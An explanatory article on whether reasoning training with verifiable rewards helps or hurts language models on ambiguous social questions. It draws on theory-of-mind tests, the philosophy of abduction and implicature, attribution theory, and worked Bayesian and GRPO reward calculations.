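# Logical Reasoning Training and Socially Ambiguous Inputs in Language Models

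## What is reasoning training, and what makes a social situation ambiguous?

Language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Since 2024, developers have trained many of them to write out their reasoning at length before they answer, partly by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. People also paste in a text message and ask what the sender meant, or describe a meeting and ask whether the boss is angry. Researchers have begun to study whether training on problems with checkable answers improves the models' responses to these social questions, worsens them or has no effect, and the results so far are mixed.

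### Chains of thought

A chain of thought (CoT) is text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. One such text is called a trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for software developers, gives an example in which a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The model divides 1071 by 462 and gets a remainder of 147, divides 462 by 147 and gets a remainder of 21, finds that 21 goes into 147 exactly, and then answers 21. Without a CoT, the model would have to find the answer in one pass.

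Reasoning training grew out of a prompting technique. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, researchers found in 2022 that models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems if the prompt contained worked examples or just asked the model to think step by step. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first model to do this without being prompted. A reasoning model is one whose developers have trained it to write a long chain of thought before its answer. A non-reasoning model answers without one, and it may be a separate model or another mode of the same model. In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry.

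A trace may not show how the model reached its answer. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 experiment in which Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model's performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse. So researchers can use a trace as evidence of why a model misjudged somebody, but that evidence is fallible.

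### How developers make a reasoning model

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages of training in unusual detail because the Allen Institute for AI published the data, code and intermediate versions for its Olmo 3 family of models. Most companies keep part of their training process secret.

During pretraining, the model first learns to predict the next token in text, in this case up to 5.9 trillion tokens of it. A shorter round on 100 billion tokens then focuses on mathematics, code and general knowledge, and already includes some thinking traces. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has had little practice responding to users.

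Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example outputs. For a reasoning model, *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes each example as a question *x*, an expert's reasoning trace *z* and a final answer *y*. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise log π(*z*, *y* | *x*), the logarithm of the probability that the model π assigns to the trace and answer given the question. From many such examples, the model learns the form of worked reasoning.

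Many requests have no single correct answer, so developers rely on human judgement for them. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own outputs, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the reward on which answers people prefer. Olmo 3's preference tuning uses a simpler related method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) notes that human raters have biases of their own, and that RLHF can amplify a model's biases by pushing the model towards the raters' biases.

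In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a rule checks the final answer and gives a reward if it is correct. The rule can compare a mathematics answer with a known solution or run code against tests. The reward reinforces any trace that led to a correct answer. Because the method depends on a reliable checker, *Native Reasoning Models* describes it as confined to fields like mathematics and code.

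Practice is messier than this sequence suggests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that made this kind of reinforcement learning famous, went through SFT and then reinforcement learning, twice. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a recipe that ends with preference tuning. The training material also extends beyond logic. The worked traces for Ministral 3 include general dialogue alongside mathematics and coding, and Ettinger and colleagues extended their reinforcement learning to general chat. "Logical training" is therefore a fair name for much of RLVR but only loosely describes the whole recipe, a distinction that matters when someone attributes a low score to logical training.

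### Switching the thinking off

Many current models let the user decide whether, or how much, they "think" (the companies' term for writing a CoT). *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that when a model is trained on both modes, the long thinking examples can outweigh the short non-thinking ones, so the model writes a trace even when the user has asked for none. To address this, A.X K2's SFT set included one thinking response and one non-thinking response for every prompt, plus an explicit instruction about which to use.

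Researchers can use the switch to put the same question to the same weights twice, once with a trace and once without, and a consistent difference between the answers must come from the change of mode. In Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, the two prompts are almost identical. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the "off" prompt as already containing an empty thinking block, so the model goes straight to its answer.

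The most capable closed models no longer let researchers turn thinking off, which limits what on-and-off comparisons can show. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 reject a request to turn it off, according to Anthropic. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists no setting without reasoning for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, though the faster GPT-6.1 Terra still has one. Google's *Gemini thinking* lists low, medium and high thinking levels for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On such models, researchers can only compare more thinking with less. Much of the clean on-and-off evidence therefore comes from open models, many of them small.

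The other limit of comparing a model with thinking on and off is that it shows what writing a trace does but not what reasoning training did, because the model has been through that training in both modes. With thinking off, it may still carry much of the training into its short answers. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment on Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion weights. The researchers multiplied the small change that reinforcement learning had made to the model's weights, then ran the model with thinking off. It began to emit the marker that closes a thinking block, although no block had opened, at about the point where the marker would appear with thinking on. Its accuracy on competition mathematics also rose towards the level of the thinking mode.

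### False beliefs and cold supervisors

Theory of mind (ToM) is the ability to infer what others believe, want, intend or feel. Psychologists have tested it in children with false-belief tasks since Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced them in 1983, and researchers now give similar tasks to language models. A typical task runs as follows.

Ben puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room. While he is out, Anna moves the ball to a box. When Ben comes back, he will look for the ball in the basket, because he last saw it there and nobody has told him it was moved. A young child who does not yet understand that other people can have false beliefs tends to say he will look in the box, where the ball really is.

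A second-order version asks about a belief about a belief. Suppose that Ben, on his way out, looks back through the window and sees Anna move the ball, but Anna does not notice him. Ben now thinks the ball is in the box, but Anna thinks he believes it is in the basket, because she doesn't know he saw her move it. To get this right, the reader has to distinguish where the ball is, what Ben saw, and what Anna knows about what Ben saw. The nesting can go further. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave nine models three tests in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*. One of these tests, HiToM, ranges from questions about where an object is to questions about fourth-order beliefs, and some of its characters deceive one another.

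These stories can be difficult, but nothing in them is vague. The text states who was in the room and who saw what, and the answer follows if we assume, as usual, that people believe what they see.

In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) put a question from an employee to three commercial models. The employee writes that a supervisor has been "unusually cold" in their last two meetings, though "nothing explicit happened", and asks, "Am I overthinking this?" The supervisor may be unhappy with the employee's work, be worried about a budget, have slept badly, or have a sick parent. Or the employee may be tired and have misread a normal manner. Careful reasoning can list these explanations and might roughly rank them, but the message doesn't contain the fact that would settle the question.

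Yuan and colleagues chose scenarios that met three conditions, which together make a good working definition of this sort of ambiguity. The behaviour had to support several plausible interpretations, nobody could verify the person's intention at the time of asking, and the interpretations had to imply different views of the relationship or different next steps. The supervisor example meets all three. An employee who has caused offence might want to apologise, while one whose supervisor is preoccupied with something else might do better to leave it alone.

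### Three kinds of social question

The examples of the ball and the supervisor differ greatly, and much ordinary conversation falls between them. Naming the different cases helps because a model can do well on one and badly on another.

A *deducible question* is one whose answer follows from facts in the text, such as "Where will Ben look for the ball?" or the question about what Anna thinks Ben thinks.

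A *favoured-reading question* is one where context makes an answer more likely without guaranteeing it. Kou and colleagues use the sentence "Some boys play." Its literal reading is that at least some boys play, and possibly all of them. Most listeners conclude that some boys play and some do not, because they suppose that a speaker who knew that all of them were playing would have said "all". This is the pragmatic reading, which includes what the speaker evidently meant. The part the speaker conveys without literally saying it, that not all the boys play, is an implicature. A further remark, such as "in fact, all of them do", can overturn the pragmatic reading without making the first sentence false.

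An *underdetermined question* is one where the available evidence supports several answers but isn't enough to choose between them. "Why has my supervisor been cold?" is an example.

Which kind a question belongs to depends on the evidence as much as on the wording. If the speaker has seen only three of the boys, "some boys play" no longer suggests much about the rest. If the supervisor had cut short a discussion of a late report, displeasure about the report would become the favoured reading. The kinds also need different marking. A deducible question has an answer key. For a question with a favoured reading, a researcher can check whether the model chose what most people would choose, although a model that insists on the literal reading has not exactly made an error of logic. For an underdetermined question, a confident answer is a mistake. Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reading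 Too Much Into It?* that evaluations of theory of mind in language models have mostly relied on predefined answers, so the published scores provide little information about cases like the supervisor's.

### The claim about logical training

*Think Socially via Cognitive Reasoning* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual training for logical reasoning is "ill-suited" to social situations. Models trained this way excel at deducing an answer step by step when somebody can verify the result, but social situations require them to interpret ambiguous cues that "rarely yield a definitive outcome". The paper attributes "cognitive rumination" to this mismatch: a model over-analyses a simple cue, repeats the same considerations and arrives late at a poor judgement. Its example is a long DeepSeek-R1 trace about a scene in which a coach picks the last member of a school robotics team.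 The paper proposes a different training method, CogFlow, to address the mismatch.

The hypothesis that logical training lowers models' scores on social questions is a causal claim, and it is easy to confuse with the observation that reasoning models score lower on those questions. The observation can be true even if the training didn't cause the lower scores.

The effect of thinking on a model's score depends on the test. Gong and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with and without thinking. On ToMATO, a test built from conversations between role-playing agents, it answered 70.5% of questions correctly without thinking and 64.8% with it. On ToMBench, which covers a wider range of mental states, thinking raised the score from 67.4% to 72.9%. A lower score with thinking may also result from the limit on response length. The study capped responses at 2,048 tokens wherever the model allowed it, and a long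 reasoning trace can reach such a cap before the model answers.

To test the second claim, a researcher would ideally take two copies of one base model, train one on mathematics and the other for just as long on something else, and give both the same social questions. Comparing finished models is a poor substitute because each reflects its whole training process. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares two versions of Olmo 3 that share a base and have had only SFT, and cautions that even this comparison does not isolate the effect of a single stage.

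Kou and colleagues followed several families of models through successive stages of training and recorded how often each version took "some" to mean "not all" when answering without a thinking trace. In Olmo 3, the rate fell from 75.6% to 39.7% after supervised fine-tuning on thinking traces, but it was 78.2% after reinforcement learning on mathematics applied directly to the same base model. In Tülu 3, another open family, the rate fell from 46.2% to 14.1% after preference tuning, and the reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards that followed made no difference. The results cover only the word "some", and Kou and colleagues stress that they are correlational. Still, the Olmo 3 results suggest that rewarding correct mathematics is not enough to make a model interpret language more literally.

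## How does interpreting a person differ from deducing an answer?

The claim that logical training is poorly suited to social situations depends on a contrast between deducing an answer and interpreting a person. Philosophers, linguists and psychologists studied that contrast long before reasoning models existed. Their accounts show fairly precisely how the ball in the basket differs from the cold supervisor, though one line of research suggests that the reasoning may be the same in both cases.

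### What a deduction guarantees

In a deduction, true premises guarantee the conclusion. If all As are Bs and this is an A, then this is a B, whatever A and B stand for. The question of where Ben will look for his ball turns into a deduction once a reader writes out the premises:

1. Ben wants the ball, and he saw it go into the basket.
2. Ben has learnt nothing since then to suggest that anyone moved it.
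3. People who see an object put somewhere, and learn of no change, believe it is still there.
4. People who want an object look for it where they believe it to be.

The first three premises establish what Ben believes, and the fourth establishes where he will look. Somebody who has never heard of Ben can check each step separately. Adding premises cannot make the argument invalid, a property that logicians call monotonicity. If it turns out that Anna texted Ben about the move, the conclusion fails, but only because premise 2 was false. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock points out that nobody can retract the conclusion of a deductive argument without also retracting a premise.

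The story doesn't quite establish premise 2, because Ben might have seen the move on a security camera. Readers ignore that possibility because they assume that a story mentions everything that matters. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, noticed that people solving puzzles do the same, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*. If the puzzle is to cross a river by canoe, they assume there is no bridge. So deducing an answer depends partly on this convention. The employee who describes a cold supervisor can't assure us that the description includes everything that matters.

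### Inference to the best explanation

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), Igor Douven gives an example of a different kind of inference. Tim and Harry had a row that ended their friendship. Someone now reports seeing them jogging together, and the natural conclusion is that they have made up. The premises don't guarantee this, and nobody has statistics on how often people who jog together after a row have made up. People draw the conclusion because it would best explain the jogging. If they then learn that Tim and Harry are former business partners with money still to settle, the conclusion no longer looks safe, even though the row and the jogging both happened.

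Interpretive reasoning means choosing among possible explanations of what a person meant or felt by how well each fits the cues and the context. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning abduction, or inference to the best explanation.

Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who coined the word "abduction", meant something slightly different by it. His pattern, which Douven sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, starts with a surprising fact C. If A were true, C would be "a matter of course", so there is reason only to suspect that A is true. Peirce thought of abduction as the way people come up with hypotheses, which they then test by other means. Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that the pattern cannot produce a hypothesis, because A already appears in it and somebody has to think of A first. The employee also has to think of possible explanations,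 since no rule generates the list of reasons a supervisor might act coldly, and an employee who knows nothing of a budget crisis may never think of one.

Modern philosophers mostly use "abduction" for the later step of choosing between hypotheses. The simplest rule is to infer that the best candidate explanation of the evidence is true. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that this may yield only "the best of a bad lot", because the true explanation may not be on the list. Adding "none of the above" makes the list complete, but as Douven notes, such a hypothesis makes no concrete predictions. For example, we couldn't use it to predict how the supervisor would behave.

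Other philosophers have tried to repair the rule. Peter Lipton required the winning explanation to be good enough, not just better than its rivals, though nobody has yet supplied a criterion for "good enough". Theo Kuipers weakened the conclusion to say only that the winner is closer to the truth than the other candidates. Gilbert Harman had set a stricter condition in 1965, requiring that one be able to reject all the alternatives before drawing the inference (quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation*). The employee cannot meet Harman's condition, because two cold meetings don't rule out a bad night's sleep.

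Norton (2016), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, argues that background facts, rather than a universal schema, justify a step like the one from coldness to annoyance. The rule about As and Bs applies equally to triangles and tax law, but the step from coldness to annoyance relies on facts about supervisors in general and this one in particular. It would be a poor inference in an office where everybody is curt.

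People also apply the method imperfectly. In some experiments that Douven reviews, people overestimated how likely a possible event was when they could think of an explanation for it, and in others they greatly overrated simple explanations. Yet in experiments that Douven analysed, participants who gave explanation more weight tended to estimate probabilities more accurately.

### How new facts overturn a conclusion

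Reasoning is defeasible when it justifies a conclusion but further information could remove that justification. Pollock distinguishes two ways this can happen. A *rebutting defeater* is a reason to think the conclusion is false. For example, someone who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white, then travels to Australia and sees a black one. An *undercutting defeater* is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is false. In Pollock's example, an ornithologist called Herbert reports that not all swans are white, and a reliable friend warns that Herbert is incompetent. The warning removes the reason for relying on Herbert, but it isn't evidence that all swans are white.

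Suppose the employee has decided that the supervisor is annoyed. A warm email from the supervisor about the employee's latest report would be a rebutting defeater. Learning that a faulty video link had made everyone in those meetings seem distant would be an undercutting defeater, and would reopen the question of whether the supervisor is annoyed. Interpreting someone well requires looking for both kinds. Undercutting defeaters are easy to miss because they concern the evidence and may have nothing to do with the supervisor's feelings.

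Pollock also considers what to do when equally good reasons conflict. In his example, Jones comes into a windowless room and reports that it is raining, then Smith, who is just as reliable, comes in and reports that it is not. Pollock argues that the people in the room should form no belief about the weather without further information. A reader should likewise form no belief about the answer to a question when the available information doesn't determine it.

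Even a high probability may not justify concluding that something is true. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, each ticket is almost certain to lose, but concluding that every ticket will lose contradicts the fact that one will win. Pollock's solution is to conclude only that each ticket is very unlikely to win. Likewise, the employee can think annoyance is the most likely explanation without concluding that the supervisor is annoyed.

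### Working out what a speaker means

Philosophers have a more detailed account of how people interpret remarks. The standard version comes from Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975), but the idea is older. The chapter *Saying, meaning, and implicating* quotes John Stuart Mill explaining in 1867 why "some" suggests "not all".

Grice starts from the idea that people normally make the contribution the conversation needs at that point, which he calls the Cooperative Principle. He spells this out in four groups of maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (*Quantity*), avoid asserting what they believe is false or lack evidence for (*Quality*), be relevant (*Relation*), and be clear, brief and orderly (*Manner*).

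Listeners use these expectations to get from the words to the meaning. Suppose a driver standing by a stranded car tells a passer-by, "I am out of petrol", and the passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner." Literally, the reply gives the location of a building. It would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought the garage might be open and have petrol to sell, so the passer-by implicates that it might.

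Another of Grice's examples takes more steps. A teacher writes a reference for a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job. The letter praises the pupil's English and regular attendance at tutorials, and ends there. The reader can reason as follows:

1. The teacher has not refused to cooperate, or there would be no letter.
2. The teacher knows the pupil, and so could have written more.
3. The teacher also knows that the reader wants more than this.
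4. So the teacher wishes to convey something without writing it down.
5. That makes sense only if the teacher thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy.

This looks like a proof by elimination, and Grice counts a result as a conversational implicature only if listeners can replace their intuition with an argument. But the last step depends on the reader having thought of every other reason for a short letter. If the reader learns that this teacher sends the same two lines for every pupil, the conclusion no longer follows, even though the letter's wording and the teacher's knowledge haven't changed.

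Grice lists what a listener has to draw on, most of which lies outside the sentence: the conventional meaning of the words and what they refer to, the Cooperative Principle, the context, background knowledge, and the fact that speaker and listener share all of this and know that they do. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how context alone can change what an answer implies. When Alan asks Barb about Paul's party and Barb answers that she has to work, she implies that she won't be there. If Alan had asked what she was doing today, the same answer would have implied only that she was going to work.

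Interpreting a remark sometimes doesn't produce a single answer. Grice imagines someone saying of a friend with a new job at a bank that he is getting on well and "hasn't been to prison yet". The speaker may mean that the friend is easily tempted, or that his colleagues are treacherous. When several explanations would each make the remark cooperative, Grice holds that the implicature is a disjunction of them, and that it is indeterminate if the list is open. On his account, a listener who insists on one exact meaning may have misunderstood the remark.

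How far anyone can calculate implicatures is still disputed. In the doctoral thesis *Conversational implicature*, Kasmirli finds numerous objections to Grice's framework and tries to rescue it as an account of what speakers *ought* to be taken to imply. Kasmirli argues that even this revised version fails to establish norms that are independent of the speaker. If that is right, an outsider who knows Grice's maxims cannot always determine what somebody implied.

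### From remarks to behaviour

Grice's account applies only when a speaker intends the listener to infer something, and the supervisor may not intend the coldness as a message. If it isn't one, the relevant work is attribution theory, the study of how people explain behaviour, which grew out of Fritz Heider's book *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958).

Malle and Ickes (2000), in *Fritz Heider*, argue that later psychologists misread Heider's book. Heider cared more about whether behaviour was intentional than about whether its cause lay in the person or the situation, which is the focus of textbook attribution theory. He held that motives give behaviour its meaning, and he treated why someone did something as a separate question from why they succeeded or failed.

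The employee has to decide whether the supervisor's coldness is deliberate before trying to explain it. If it is, the employee should ask what the supervisor intends by it, and Grice's methods may help. If exhaustion caused it, the coldness carries no message, and an employee who looks for one will imagine it.

Heider's best-known experiment, run with Marianne Simmel in 1944, shows how readily people find intentions. Nearly everyone who watched their film of moving geometric shapes described it in terms of love, power and fighting. Malle and Ickes point out that Heider had planned the large triangle as a bully and the two smaller shapes as a pair of lovers or friends, so the viewers were recovering a story he had put there. The experiment is usually taken to show that people project minds onto anything that moves. People in an office have no guarantee that there is a story behind the behavior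 they see.

Surface cues also reveal less about a person's state of mind than one might expect. Heider and Simmel, in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, remark that earlier studies left the impression that facial expressions alone do little to help people understand one another. Reisenzein and Rudolph, in *The Discovery of Common-Sense Psychology*, explain Heider's view that inferring a state of mind is generally impossible without a huge amount of other knowledge about the person or people in general.

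Knowing how a person's behaviour varies can help explain it. Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory* gives the example of Tom, who laughs at every comedian when nobody else does. The explanation probably lies in Tom and not in the comedians. Similarly, a supervisor who is cold to one employee and friendly to everyone else probably has a reason connected with that employee. The comparison narrows down where the cause lies, but it doesn't identify the motive, which could be anger, embarrassment or guilt.

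### Five differences

The ball and the supervisor stand at opposite ends of the comparison.

| | Where will Ben look? | Why is the supervisor cold? |
|---|---|---|
| What licenses a step? | A rule that holds for any subject matter | Facts about people, the office and this supervisor |
| Can new facts overturn the conclusion? | Only by showing that a premise was false | Yes, even if every earlier observation was correct |
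| How many hypotheses stay alive? | One | Several, and the true one may be missing |
| What counts as finished? | The conclusion follows from the premises | The remaining doubt no longer affects what to do, or time runs out |
| Who can check the result? | Anyone who has the premises | The supervisor, perhaps |

The stranded driver's case falls between the two. The driver's interpretation of the passer-by's remark is open to correction, like any interpretation, but the passer-by wants to be understood, and the driver can ask whether the garage is open. Asking the supervisor is less reliable, because the supervisor may politely deny being annoyed or may not know why the meetings went badly. A colleague can judge whether the employee's reasoning was sensible, but sensible reasoning can still lead to a false conclusion.

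Interpreting a person has no natural end point, unlike a proof, which is finished once the conclusion follows. Someone who waits for the same kind of completeness when interpreting a supervisor's mood can keep producing explanations indefinitely. This lack of an end point may be one source of the over-analysis that Zhou and colleagues call cognitive rumination.

### The supervisor in numbers

Probability theory offers a way to keep several hypotheses alive and still reach a usable answer. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis *H* after some evidence *E*:

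P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*)

P(*H*) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. P(*E* | *H*) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true. P(*E*) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the results, called posteriors, add up to 1.

Suppose the employee considers three explanations and treats them as the only ones. All the numbers here are invented.

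| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of coldness | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annoyed with me | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Under pressure | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Nothing in particular | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The products add up to 0.52, and dividing each by 0.52 gives the posteriors, which total slightly more than 1 because of rounding. Annoyance is more likely than pressure to produce coldness, but pressure was much more common to begin with, so it remains the most probable explanation.

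The employee then hears that the supervisor was warm to everyone else that week. A supervisor under pressure would probably be short with the whole team, so this news has a low likelihood under the pressure explanation. Each explanation's product from the first table is then multiplied by its new likelihood.

| Explanation | Earlier product | Likelihood of warmth to others | New product | Posterior |
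|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annoyed with me | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0.096 | 0.67 |
| Under pressure | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.21 |
| Nothing in particular | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.018 | 0.13 |

One fact has changed which explanation is more likely. Before it, pressure was nearly twice as probable as annoyance, but now annoyance is about three times as probable as pressure. The first conclusion was reasonable given the evidence at the time. The second is still far from certain. There is a one-in-three chance that the supervisor isn't annoyed, which the employee might want to consider before apologising.

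### Is interpretation just a calculation?

There is a strong objection to contrasting interpretation with deduction in this way. Bayes' rule is a theorem, so once the employee has the numbers, the posteriors follow with certainty and anyone can check them. Even the reversal is less of a difference than it seems, because the probability of pressure *given the coldness alone* is still 0.58 after the news about the supervisor's warmth. The second table gives a different probability, the one conditional on both facts. On this view, Ben's case and the supervisor's involve the same kind of reasoning and differ only in their premises, which are certain in one and probabilistic in the other.

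Bayesian models of theory of mind give the objection some empirical support. These models treat a person's actions as the product of beliefs and desires, and use Bayes' rule to infer those beliefs and desires from the actions. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) reviews models that make precise numerical predictions of people's judgements about others' goals, beliefs and emotions, and about what speakers mean.

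In one of their illustrations, Ali chooses a bar *b* after work with a probability proportional to exp(quality(*b*) − distance(*b*)), so he favours good bars near his office. Zoe doesn't know where he works, but if she meets him in a bar near City Hall, she can use the model in reverse and raise her estimate of the probability that he works nearby. She infers something hidden about Ali from what he did, using only arithmetic.

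The usual reply is that somebody had to supply the model. A programmer decided that Ali cares only about quality and distance. Chandra and colleagues observe that researchers have built each existing model for a particular person doing a particular task, such as a graduate student choosing among food trucks. They propose a programming language called memo, with terms such as "thinks", "knows" and "chooses", as a model of the general theory behind all of these. Memo can detect some incoherent programs, such as one in which Zoe heads straight for the bar Ali is in although she doesn't know where he is, because her choice would depend on something she doesn't know. But it would accept a coherent program that omits a fact that might affect Ali's choice, such as that his former girlfriend works at the best bar in town.

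Probability theory raises the same difficulty because, as Douven writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it yields new probabilities from old ones but "does not give us probabilities from scratch". One traditional remedy is to give every hypothesis an equal prior unless there is some reason not to, but the priors then depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Annoyance starts at one half if the options are "annoyed" and "not annoyed", but at one third if they are annoyance, pressure and nothing in particular. Lipton proposed that people use inference to the best explanation within the calculation, setting their priors, and where necessary their likelihoods, by considering how well each hypothesis explains things.

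The result in the supervisor example depends heavily on these choices. Suppose the employee decides that a supervisor under pressure might well stay friendly with everyone else, and raises that likelihood from 0.1 to 0.4. Pressure then becomes the most probable explanation again, at 0.51 against 0.41 for annoyance. Or suppose the employee thinks of a fourth explanation, that the supervisor knows the employee's job is about to be cut and finds the meetings awkward. If this explanation gets a prior of 0.1, taken from "nothing in particular", and a likelihood of 0.8 for both the coldness and the warmth to others, the probability of annoyance falls from 0.67 to 0.48 and the new explanation gets 0.32. Until the employee thought of it, the calculation had in effect given it a probability of zero.

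Researchers can hand part of this judgement to a language model, as Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, did. Their program learns the rules of simple video games from its own play and from advice written by an earlier player. It scores each theory *T* of the rules by

P(*T* | *E*, *L*) ∝ P(*E* | *T*) × P(*L* | *T*) × P(*T*)

where *E* is the experience of playing and *L* is the advice. The researchers chose the priors themselves, including a 0.25 chance that any two kinds of object interact. For the likelihood of the advice, they gave a description of the theory to the language model LLaMA-3.1-70B and measured the probability it assigned to the adviser's exact words. A game with just five objects allows more than 10²⁰ theories, so the program keeps 20 at a time and revises them as it goes.

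With this method, advice helped both people and the program learn faster, even though Colas and colleagues acknowledge that the language model is not an accurate model of human speakers. They argue that only the relative likelihoods matter. In the games, a program with the wrong theory soon loses a life and can correct itself, but an employee with the wrong theory about a supervisor may never find out.

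Some Bayesians accept the point about missing numbers and recommend using the rule only where people can determine the probabilities with some objectivity, or where enough evidence will arrive to outweigh the priors. Two cold meetings hardly meet either condition. A defender of the objection has a better answer, which is that deduction doesn't supply its own premises either. That is correct, so the remaining difference is in who does which part of the work, rather than in the arithmetic. Whoever writes a false-belief story supplies the premises, and the reader only has to combine them. The employee has to come up with the hypotheses and judge how people behave under each before doing the easy work of combining them. A language model could get those earlier steps wrong and misjudge the supervisor, even if it did every multiplication in the tables correctly.

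### Theory or simulation

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how people make those judgements. According to the "theory-theory", people use something like a scientific theory, a set of general principles about how beliefs and desires lead to actions. According to simulation theory, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman and others have defended, people use their own minds as the model. They imagine being in someone else's position, notice what they would feel or do, and attribute that to the other person.

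Chandra and colleagues describe a long-standing problem for the theory-theory. A finite set of principles about minds would have to cover every social situation, and applying it seems to require unlimited knowledge of everything else. To interpret someone in a maze, one needs to know that people can't walk through walls, which isn't part of a theory of mind. Chandra and colleagues propose letting the theory draw on outside knowledge, as a program calls other programs. Simulation avoids some of the difficulty because the person imagining the situation already has this knowledge.

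If people do simulate, part of an interpretation never takes the form of a premise. The employee might reach a likelihood of 0.6 for coldness under pressure by remembering how a bad week feels, and be unable to cite any principle for it. A reader could check the arithmetic that followed but not the number itself. Colas and colleagues did something somewhat similar with LLaMA. Instead of writing rules about how advisers talk, they had the language model play the adviser.

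The employee must still choose which circumstances to imagine, so simulation doesn't solve the problem of the missing hypothesis. It also works best between people who are alike. An employee who gets chattier under stress would imagine the supervisor having a bad week, not expect that to make the supervisor cold, and conclude too quickly that the supervisor was annoyed.

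## What does rewarding one correct answer teach a model?

A developer who trains a model with RLVR needs an answer key, which the case of the employee with the cold supervisor doesn't have. A key is easy to write for mathematics problems, because everyone who solves a problem correctly gets the same number. When reasonable people disagree about a question, the developer has to choose somebody's answer, and a little algebra shows how that choice affects the model.

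### How GRPO scores a group of answers

The common algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, each with its own chain of thought. DeepSeek used 64 per question, and later experiments often use 8 or 16.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. (DeepSeek's original version used a trained model to score the answers. In RLVR a rule does it.)
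3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
4. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest.

For answer *i* with reward *r*ᵢ, the advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

Earlier algorithms trained a second model, about as large as the first, to estimate how well the first would do. GRPO uses the group's mean score instead. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this saves memory, but that GRPO usually needs more samples per question because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the other answers in its group.

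With groups of eight, the formula gives these values:

| Correct answers | Mean reward | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a correct answer when most of the eight answers to a question are wrong, and strongly discourages a wrong answer when most are right. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the question contributes nothing to that update. Every token in an answer also receives the same advantage, so a pointless step in a trace that ends correctly gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

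### The best answer to a contested question

Suppose someone changes the evening's plans and a friend replies, "Fine, do what you want." In a hypothetical survey, 60% of people think the friend is annoyed (reading A) and 40% think the friend doesn't mind (reading B). A developer trains a model to answer whether the friend is annoyed. A randomly chosen person checks each answer and accepts it if it matches their own reading.

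Let *p* be the share of people who choose A, and *q* the probability that the model answers A. The model matches the person if both say A or both say B, so the expected reward is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*q*

The expected reward is a straight line in *q*. If *p* is above one half, the line slopes upwards and the model does best at *q* = 1. With *p* = 0.6, a model that always answers A earns 0.60 on average. A model that answers A 60% of the time, matching human opinion, earns only 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52.

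Whether the majority is 51% or 99%, the best policy is to give the majority's reading every time, so the model's answers no longer show how large the majority was.

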